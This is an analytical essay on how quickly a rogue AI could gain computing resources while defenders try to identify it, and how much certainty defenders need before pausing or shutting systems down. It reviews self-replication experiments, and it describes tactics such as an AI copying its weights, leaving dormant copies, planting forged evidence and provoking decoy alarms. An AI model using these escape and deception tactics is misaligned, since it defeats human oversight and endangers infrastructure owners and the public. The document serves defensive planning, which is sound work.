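Suppose a bank hires a company to test its defences with AI agents. The agents break into several machines, copy their tools across the network and avoid the bank's monitoring. A cloud provider sees this and suspects a rogue AI. The conduct is convincing evidence of an intrusion, and more hours of watching might make the provider more confident in its mistake, as happened in Kabul.

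A call to the bank should settle the matter if the provider reaches the right person. Companies often hide such tests from their security staff to see how the staff respond, so the person who answers may honestly deny that a test is under way. The bank could avoid this by naming a contact who knows about every test. The provider should use a phone number it already had, because an AI could supply a false one and confirm its own story.

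Permission for a test also has limits. OpenAI's July test, for example, did not cover attacking Hugging Face. The provider should therefore ask whether the bank approved these actions against these machines, and stop any agents that have gone further. If nobody answers, it could pause the agents' connections for an hour. That might spoil a legitimate test, but the company could run it again.

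## How much a delay is worth to an AI that is gaining resources

A provider that has paused a security test loses little by taking the time to telephone the bank, but a rogue AI that is still acquiring computers could control many more of them by the time anyone identifies it. How many more depends on how fast it grows and how much of that growth defenders can stop without knowing whose AI it is.

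### The arithmetic of doubling

If an AI's computing power doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D days. The table gives this factor for the eleven days it took to identify the Hugging Face intruder and the 123 days before the American government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for SolarWinds.

| Doubling time | Growth in 11 days | Growth in 123 days |
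|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,048 times | about 10^37 times |
| 7 days | 3.0 times | about 195,000 times |
| 30 days | 1.3 times | 17 times |
| 90 days | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |

Finding the culprit a week sooner would leave the defender facing an AI with about 15 per cent fewer resources if those resources double every 30 days, and half as many if they double every seven. Faster forensics is therefore much more valuable against a fast-growing AI, but early in an investigation the defender may not know how fast the AI is growing.

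These factors multiply whatever the AI had when the delay began. An AI that triples from two servers to six is still a small problem, which one cloud company could probably deal with in an afternoon, but one that triples from 20,000 servers to 60,000 is a much larger problem.

### Running out of machines

Growth of 10^37 times is impossible, because an AI can't take over more computers than exist. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, describe this kind of limit with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics. They applied it to Code Red, a self-copying worm that spread in July 2001:

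da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the number of new machines that each infected one finds per hour at the start. The last term is the share still uninfected. This share is close to 1 at first, so growth is nearly exponential, but the share falls towards zero as the worm runs out of targets.

Suppose a rogue AI controls 10 of the 10,000 machines it could use, and at first doubles that number every day. After eleven days it would have about 6,700 machines, compared with 20,480 if there were no limit. A second eleven-day delay would add only about 3,300 more, because few machines would be left to take. Delay therefore helps the AI most while it still has room to grow.

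Nobody knows where the ceiling would be for a real rogue AI. It depends on how many suitable machines have flaws the AI can exploit, and it would rise if the AI became better at hacking or learned to run on weaker hardware.

### Removal that needs no attribution

Defenders can also take machines back during the investigation by cleaning them, replacing stolen passwords or suspending accounts. If the AI's resources grow at a rate g and defenders remove them at a rate r, the net growth rate is g − r, and a delay of D days multiplies the resources by e^((g − r) × D). Here g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in days, so for an AI that doubles every seven days, g is about 9.9 per cent a day.

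| Share removed per day | AI's size after 11 days | AI's size after 123 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 times | about 195,000 times |
| 5% | 1.7 times | about 415 times |
| 9.9% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 15% | 0.57 times | 0.002 times |

When r equals g, the delay gives the AI no growth, although the AI can still do harm with the resources it already has. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) finds a similar condition in a model of AI agents that employees use without their company's approval. When some of these agents create others, the total number stays bounded only if the company retires agents faster than they multiply. The paper's parameter values are illustrative, as are the removal rates in the table.

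Defenders slowed the Code Red worm without knowing who had written it. In the first outbreak, each infected server found about 1.8 others per hour. The worm then stopped spreading until 1 August, as it was programmed to do. When it resumed, each infected server found only about 0.7 others per hour. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the eleven days between. These repairs lowered g rather than raising r, and they didn't stop the worm from spreading.

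Average removal rates can be misleading if some machines are well hidden. Suppose defenders remove 15 per cent of the visible machines each day, but cannot see a tenth of the AI's machines, which double every week. After eleven days, the AI would have about 19 per cent fewer machines in total, and the defenders would think they were winning. But the hidden machines would have tripled, and they would soon outnumber all the machines the defenders had removed.

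### A population threshold

The rates g and r may also change with the AI's size. A large population of agents might be easier to notice, but it might also be better at breaking into computers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model the second possibility. In each round, a population of N agents makes a joint attempt to get computers for more agents. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Whether or not it succeeds, the population loses a fraction μ of its agents. The expected change per round is:

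N × (κp − μ)

The population therefore grows if p is above μ/κ. If the agents work separately, p depends only on how capable each one is. If they share discoveries and divide up the work, p rises with N, and the population may have a critical size above which it grows even if the individual agents don't improve.

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time but need 20 per cent to break even. Each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2 per cent. The critical size is then:

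16 × (0.90 ÷ 0.80)^(1 ÷ 0.035) ≈ 463 agents

A developer who tested only 16 of these agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 would shrink too. But if defenders could suspend enough accounts to cut a population of 600 below the threshold of 463, it would decline without anyone identifying its owner, as long as they kept up the same rate of losses.

Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, so comparing 463 with the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack would be meaningless. They don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI's published data on groups of agents doing cybersecurity tasks stops at 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

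### When the defender grows too

A defender may also gain computing power, better tools and more staff during a long investigation. The AI's size relative to the defender then grows at the AI's growth rate minus the defender's. Suppose the AI doubles every 30 days and the defender's capacity doubles every 60 days. After 123 days the AI would be 17 times as large, but its size relative to the defender would have increased only about fourfold. If the defender's capacity doubled every 20 days instead, the delay would shift the balance in the defender's favour.

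Comparing the AI's growth with the defender's can make a delay look safer than it is. The defender's growth counts only to the extent that someone directs it against the AI, so a cloud company's new chips don't help if they are all serving customers. Some harms also depend on the AI's absolute size. An AI with 17 times as many machines may be able to attack 17 times as many hospitals, even if the police have bought more computers.

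### How fast worms have spread

Worms show how quickly software can copy itself when it meets little resistance. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001 (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes. Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of 1.8 new servers per hour for each infected server to their data, which implies about 23 minutes, so the doubling time is uncertain even for a well-observed outbreak.

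Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, was far faster. CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. Many networks began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved congestion but came too late to limit the spread. An eleven-day search for its author would have let Slammer infect hardly any more machines, because few vulnerable ones were left. Only an automatic defence, or the patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier, could have made much difference.

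A large AI model can't spread like Slammer, which fit into a single 404-byte packet and ran on ordinary servers. The largest model copied between machines in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) takes up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times as much. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half hours. The receiving machine would then need two H100s, powerful AI chips that most computers on the internet don't have. The AI would also have to install the software that runs the model, and every failed step would slow it down.

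So worm speeds are best treated as an upper bound on how fast a large AI could spread, and one it is very unlikely to approach. A small program controlled by an AI elsewhere could spread much faster than the AI itself, but it would add little to the AI's ability to think.

### What the replication tests found

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, METR concluded in 2024 that no decisive barrier would prevent rogue AIs from multiplying at scale, for example by paying for computing power with the proceeds of email scams. METR based this on an analysis of possible routes rather than a test. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench separately measured the skills an AI would need to copy itself and survive, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries, but RepliBench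 did not test whether a model could combine the skills.

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still classes the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative. It bases this on RepliBench and one other study from 2025, which have conflicting results. Neither shows an AI replicating repeatedly despite realistic obstacles. This classification seems fair for those two studies, but tests from 2026 go considerably further.

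Air and colleagues gave AI agents the address of a vulnerable web server and told them to break in and install a working copy of a model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model that runs on a single high-end chip, succeeded in a third of the attempts in which it didn't refuse. In one run it spread from Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next server through a different flaw, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

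Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, the population would double about every two and a half hours and pass a million in roughly two days. But that would require a million poorly protected servers with suitable chips. The experimenters supplied the targets, which had simple flaws, no active defences and passwords stored where an intruder could find them. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main bottleneck on the real internet. The test is therefore good evidence of how quickly an AI can copy itself, but very little evidence of how quickly it would grow.

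*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring growth. The researchers released a worm driven by an open-weight model into a simulated company network of 33 machines, where it had to find its own targets and ways in. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. Only five of the 33 were set up as machines with AI chips, so copies on the others had to query a model running elsewhere.

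The number of infected machines initially grew in a roughly straight line, then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. Under linear growth, each extra day of delay adds about the same number of machines instead of multiplying them, so 2^(D/T) would badly overstate what the AI gains. It isn't clear that growth would stay linear on a larger network, where more copies could work without interfering with one another.

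The experiment was in some respects easier for the worm than a real network would be. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and there was no active defence. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of chips outside the simulated network, which may have sped up the spread. In a separate test, the worm set up its own copy of the model on a captured machine in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. But Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, and used a fairly small model from 2025. They also made surviving copies able to break back into cleaned machines, which would reduce the defenders' effective removal rate.

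Anthropic reported newer tests in October 2026. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, but models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up their weights) struggled to finish. Qwen3.6-27B is below that size, so its success in Air and colleagues' tests probably reflects an easier task.

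KSL, a Utah news site, reports that Anthropic thinks small models may be months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. That would greatly increase the number of machines an AI could spread to, although an AI small enough to run on an oven would presumably be less capable than one in a data centre.

### Which doubling times are plausible

An AI can grow by renting computers as well as by breaking into them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that pays for servers with Bitcoin and uses them to run copies of itself. The software ran on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so the paper shows that the mechanism works but not that it would be profitable.

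For an AI that rents chips, the doubling time depends on its profit margin. An A100, the chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B, rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $36 a day at $1.50 an hour. An AI that earned just under $40 a day with each chip, and spent all of it on the next day's rent, would double its number of chips in a week. It probably could not keep this up for long, because it would need ever more customers or scam victims. Large cloud companies also check identities, and the marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency have far fewer chips. Stolen cloud accounts could provide more computing power at once, but a sudden jump in the bill may alert the owner.

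No one seems to have measured how quickly an AI spreading on the open internet would double its resources. A rough guess from the tests is that doubling could take hours inside a badly protected network full of AI chips, until the AI had taken them all. Three days to three weeks seems more plausible for an AI that had to search the internet for such machines or steal accounts. Its resources would then grow between 1.4-fold and 13-fold during an eleven-day delay. Growth could easily be slower if the AI had to pay for it through honest work or scams. A 13-fold increase would be a serious problem for defenders but a 1.4-fold increase would not, so the existing evidence can't settle how urgent attribution is.

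Any estimate will also go out of date quickly. On the test by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the attempts it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent, though it was installing a copy of a Qwen model instead of its own weights.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A rogue AI might also start by using its developer's own chips, so it would not have to search for hardware. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this means the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high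 priority.

In the growth model, the removal rate would far exceed the growth rate once the company started searching. A delay in identifying the agents would then matter mainly because it postponed the search, as it did at OpenAI in July.

METR's findings may already be too reassuring. The assessment period ended in March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies were also free to withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, though it stands by its conclusions. Encouragingly, agents were much worse at stealth and at predicting an opponent's moves than at ordinary software work, and they would need both skills to survive a determined search.

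### Gains that do not depend on growth

Some of an AI's most valuable gains happen only once. If it copies a developer's unreleased model to an outside server, it gets the full benefit immediately, and finding the culprit a week later won't undo the theft. The defender therefore has to consider how likely the theft is to happen during the delay. If an AI has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding each day, the chance that it will have succeeded is about 20 per cent after eleven days and 92 per cent after 123. The first day of waiting is as dangerous as any later one, so the defender can't safely wait to see whether the AI is growing.

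A single hidden copy can also undo most of a successful clean-up. If defenders remove 999 of an AI's 1,000 copies, the last one needs about ten doublings to replace them, which would take about 70 days if the number of copies doubles every week, or ten days if it doubles every day. The copy might also do nothing for months. Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that a worm that spread for ten minutes and then went quiet might take hours or days to identify, and that defenders might never find many of the infected machines. A dormant AI would still take up a lot of disk space, but so do the legitimate models that many companies store.

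Other acts are irreversible and need almost no resources. An AI with one server could publish stolen weights for anyone to download, or delete a hospital's only copy of its records. Knowing how quickly the AI's resources double would not help a defender predict either act.

The July intrusion also shows that growth alone is an incomplete measure of what a delay is worth to an AI. Hugging Face had already cut off the agents, so they gained no more machines there in the week before OpenAI identified itself as the source. But that week gave other agents time to break back into OpenAI's systems, using key material left on its package server. If OpenAI had recognised its agents a few days earlier, it would probably have shut down that server before the other agents found the key.

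## How much certainty to require when waiting is costly

Waiting for proof can allow more harm, but acting too early may hurt someone innocent. Decision theory has a simple rule for deciding how sure the defender should be, based on how bad each mistake would be.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let C be the cost of acting against something harmless, L the loss from failing to act against a real threat, and p the probability that the threat is real. Acting costs (1 − p) × C on average, because it is a mistake only if there is no threat. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when:

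p > C ÷ (C + L)

The probability required before acting depends only on how bad it is to miss a real case relative to raising a false alarm. In an example from *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is a one-in-four chance that the case is real.

Suppose that leaving a rogue AI running does 50 times as much harm as wrongly pausing one workload. Pausing is then justified if the probability that the AI is rogue is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. Wrongly attacking a foreign data centre might be as harmful as leaving the AI running, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. Evidence that raised the probability of a rogue AI from 1 to 17 per cent would therefore justify the pause but not the attack.

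A defender who acts at exactly the 2 per cent threshold will pause about 50 innocent workloads for every rogue one. The rule allows this because the 50 mistaken pauses together do as much harm as missing one rogue AI. Both sets of harm figures are invented, and a real defender would have to guess them.

The rule also assumes that acting against a real threat works and does no harm. That is roughly true of a pause, but a bomb kills a data centre's night staff whether or not a rogue AI is running there. If acting does the full harm C whether or not the threat is real, the threshold becomes C ÷ L. It stays at 2 per cent for the pause but rises from 50 to 100 per cent for the attack, which is then never worth making. So even by the rule's own logic, 50 per cent is probably too low for an attack.

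### Why the law often demands more

*On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) discusses the American judge Richard Posner's view that legal standards are probability thresholds, which could vary with the stakes of each error. The balance of probabilities fits when both errors are equally bad. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent.

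But the law doesn't leave this calculation entirely to defenders. Whoever estimates L controls the threshold, and an official who claims that a missed threat would be a million times worse than a mistaken raid could order raids on one-in-a-million suspicions. A fixed standard makes such abuse harder. People also have rights that a government may not override just to reduce total harm slightly.

The rule adds up harms as if one person bore them all. In practice, a small business may lose its servers to make a distant hospital safer. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that decision-makers may include other values, such as aversion to risk or priority for the worse off, and these can change the threshold.

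Defenders can also easily omit escalation from C. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action over Iraq, someone broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that investigators first blamed Iraq and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

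Legal standards of proof may not be right either. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the best threshold depends on almost none of the factors behind those standards and balances deterring harm against discouraging lawful activity. For example, if cloud companies suspended anyone with a 2 per cent chance of running a rogue AI, security researchers might stop running legitimate tests.

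Too much caution can also weaken deterrence. In the model by Baliga and his co-authors, a defender may already have enough evidence to retaliate. A more precise test would strengthen the evidence in some such cases and weaken it in others. If the defender then stopped retaliating in the weaker cases, attackers would face less risk overall. This matters for deterring governments and criminals who fear retaliation, and perhaps people tempted to release an AI, but an AI with no operator may not respond to threats at all.

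### Deciding while the evidence arrives

The cost-ratio rule treats the decision as if it were made once, but investigators learn more each day. They can track their progress in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1 per cent becomes −4.6, 50 per cent becomes zero and 95 per cent becomes 2.9. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, and each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

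In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that compares such a running total with an upper and a lower limit. After each observation, the investigator acts if the total has passed the upper limit, drops the case if it has passed the lower one, and otherwise keeps looking. *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (2022) explains that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, if the observations are independent and follow the same distribution. A provider can also use the lower limit to decide when to restart a workload that it has paused.

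The table shows a defender who starts at 1 per cent and gains one unit of evidence a day.

| Required probability | Days needed | AI's growth if it doubles daily | AI's growth if it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 4.6 | 24 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 7.5 | 186 times | 2.1 times |
| 99% | 9.2 | 584 times | 2.5 times |

Requiring 95 per cent certainty instead of 50 delays action by 2.9 days. In that time, the AI grows about 7.7-fold if it doubles daily and 1.3-fold if it doubles weekly. Real evidence arrives much less regularly than this calculation assumes. In the Hugging Face case, the decisive clues came together on one day.

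Wald's test keeps the number of observations low, but it doesn't account for the harm the AI may do while the defender gathers them. A defender who can wait should compare C with D, the extra harm that waiting would allow, which may be much smaller than L. If waiting would resolve the uncertainty, the defender should act now only when p exceeds C ÷ (C + D).

Suppose that shutting down a cloud region by mistake would cause 100 units of harm. If defenders have already cut the suspected AI's connections and waiting a few more days would add only 5 units, they should wait unless they are at least 95 per cent sure. If waiting would add 100 units, 50 per cent is enough.

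### When the AI plants evidence

An AI that can disguise itself slows the investigation. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) considers an opponent that knows all the earlier observations and chooses the source of the next one from a limited set. A modified version of Wald's test still works, but the defender can count on only as much evidence per observation as it would get if guilty and innocent AIs looked as alike as possible.

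If disguise halves the rate at which evidence accumulates, to half a unit a day, the defender reaches 50 per cent confidence after 9.2 days and 95 per cent after 15.1. Waiting for the stricter standard now takes another 5.9 days, in which an AI that doubles daily would grow about 59-fold. Deception therefore makes it riskier to wait for a high standard, while also giving the defender more reason to want one.

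Waiting may also never produce an answer. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) limits how far the opponent can alter the evidence, because otherwise investigators might never learn the truth. If a rogue AI's traffic looks exactly like ordinary software's, watching it for another month will not help.

The chance of forgery also limits what any one source can prove. Suppose that if a company were innocent, there would be a 5 per cent chance that someone had forged server logs to frame it. However damning the logs look, they are at most 20 times as likely to appear if the company is responsible as if it isn't. They can raise a 1 per cent suspicion to at most about 17 per cent, and raising it further takes evidence that the forger could not have accessed.

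### Starting with small measures

These calculations support a graduated response, in which defenders take mild, reversible measures on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before doing anything severe. Cutting a suspect's connections early reduces D, so the defender has more time to investigate, but this won't help if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and disrupts at most a single data centre. The next includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of networks. The most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably affect billions of people. This class requires extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level.

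If an AI resisted control, officials would move up these classes in steps and keep each measure in place until they verified that the threat was gone. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash.

The order of the steps seems right, but the proposal sets no probability for any of them, because it leaves detection and verification out of scope. Gruetzemacher concedes that verifying with high confidence may take a while. Officials would also have to know whether an AI was resisting on purpose before choosing between the two approaches, and that may be one of the last things they learn.

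### Asset freezes

Some government powers already work this way. Britain's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010* set two thresholds. The Treasury could freeze someone's money for 30 days if it reasonably suspected them of involvement in terrorism, or for a year, with the option to renew, if it reasonably believed they were involved. In both cases it also had to judge that the freeze was necessary to protect the public.

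According to HM Treasury's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Terrorist Asset Freezing etc. Act 2010* (2016), the longer freezes covered 58 people and organisations in the first five years. The Treasury revoked 16 designations and let 14 expire, though these may not all have been mistakes. It made no 30-day freezes, the part of the law most like an early pause, so there is no record by which to judge them. Parliament has since replaced these powers.

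The legal charity JUSTICE objected to the scheme before it became law, pointing out in *Terrorist Asset Freezing etc Bill House of Lords Report Stage* (2010) that a freeze could fall on people who had not been arrested or charged. They would have to go to court to challenge it, often without knowing the case against them. A company whose servers were shut down because of secret intelligence about an AI would have the same problem.

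The UN's record suggests that reviews matter, because many of its sanctions listings were dropped after a closer look. Governments must freeze the assets of people and organisations on the Security Council's list of Islamic State and al-Qaida suspects. By September 2024, a council committee had decided 102 requests for removal from the list and granted 71 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2024). That 70 per cent rate can't be applied to the whole list, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply and some may have changed their ways since they were listed.

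Reviews can also come too late. Canada declared an emergency in February 2022 over protest blockades and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts. The emergency lasted nine days. Nearly four years later, the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* confirmed that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. The court also found that making banks disclose customers' property without a warrant breached the right against unreasonable searches. Mondaq's *Freedom Convoy Federal Court of Appeal Upholds Finding of No Emergency* notes that no neutral person had to approve these searches beforehand. A provider could avoid that mistake by having an independent reviewer on call.

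### Quarantine

Health authorities can quarantine people on much weaker suspicion. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a dangerous lung disease, Taiwan quarantined 151,460 people, most of them at home for 10 to 14 days. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* (Hsieh, King and colleagues, 2005) reports that only 24 of them had the disease, or about one in 6,300. By the cost-ratio rule, quarantining a typical person in this group made sense only if missing a case was at least about 6,300 times as bad as one needless quarantine.

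That ratio is less absurd than it sounds. Doctors reported one woman at Taipei's Hoping Hospital as a suspected case on 9 April, but reviewers did not classify her as a probable case until 25 April because she had no apparent contact with another patient. By then, Taiwan's largest cluster of infections had already forced the hospital to close. Quarantined patients got a diagnosis 1.2 days after their symptoms began, compared with 2.9 days for others. *The expected economic burden on the healthcare system because of quarantining patients* cites a separate estimate that quarantine prevented about 461 infections and 62 deaths, or one death for roughly every 2,400 people confined.

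Taiwan could still have been more selective. All 24 cases were among the 55,632 people in the group meant for close contacts of suspected patients, and none were among the 95,828 people quarantined as travellers from affected areas. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be to pause only the workloads that had communicated with a compromised machine, instead of every workload running the same model.

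Support for the people affected can make such measures easier to accept. *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* (Cetron and Simone, 2004) reports that Toronto recommended quarantine for about 30,000 people and needed enforcement orders in only 27 cases. The city's programme provided food and financial help. Cloud companies could compensate customers they paused by mistake, which would also give the companies a reason to be careful.

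### Temporary measures that persist

Critics of emergency powers worry that governments rarely give them up. As Little recounts on history.com, a US Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, one declared in 1933. Congress ended them with a 1976 law. But the emergency that President Carter declared in 1979 to block Iranian government property was still in force in 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The president can extend such an emergency each year by issuing a short notice.

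A stricter expiry rule could help. Under the British law, the Treasury could not repeat a 30-day freeze without substantially new evidence. Some authorities also end measures that are becoming less effective, as China did in July 2009 when it dropped mandatory quarantine for H1N1 flu less than two months after Beijing's first case. A pause on a suspected rogue AI could end after a day unless a second official saw new evidence.

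Severe measures are harder to lift, because an AI might leave a dormant copy that restarts once defenders relax. If officials must first prove that no copy exists, they may never lift the restrictions. It would be better to replace a network shutdown with checks on the machines that could run the model, and accept some risk that a copy remains.

### Provoked false alarms

A rogue AI could also exploit a low threshold by planting suspicious files on innocent companies' machines. If it provoked 1,000 mistaken pauses, each doing 1 unit of harm, the total harm would be 20 times that of missing one rogue workload. It could also hide among its decoys. If only 1 per cent of alarms were real and the defender couldn't tell which, a defender with a 2 per cent threshold would ignore them all.

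A hundred similar alarms in one afternoon suggest a single attacker, so the defender would be wrong to treat those alarms as unrelated. Each decoy may also leave traces of whoever planted it. Less disruptive measures help too. If blocking only a workload's new connections cut the harm from a mistake from 1 to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent and the decoys would do a tenth of the damage.

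Defenders can remove some false alarms themselves. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to run a test. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because the defender can take the remaining alarms more seriously. They also find that the defender may do best to commit in advance to a milder response when an attack is especially hard to attribute.

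Automatic measures are the easiest to trigger deliberately. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if someone tampers with the breakers. This would stop an AI from disabling a breaker, but it would also let the AI cause an outage by tampering with one. In a hospital, a person should therefore decide whether to disconnect anything.
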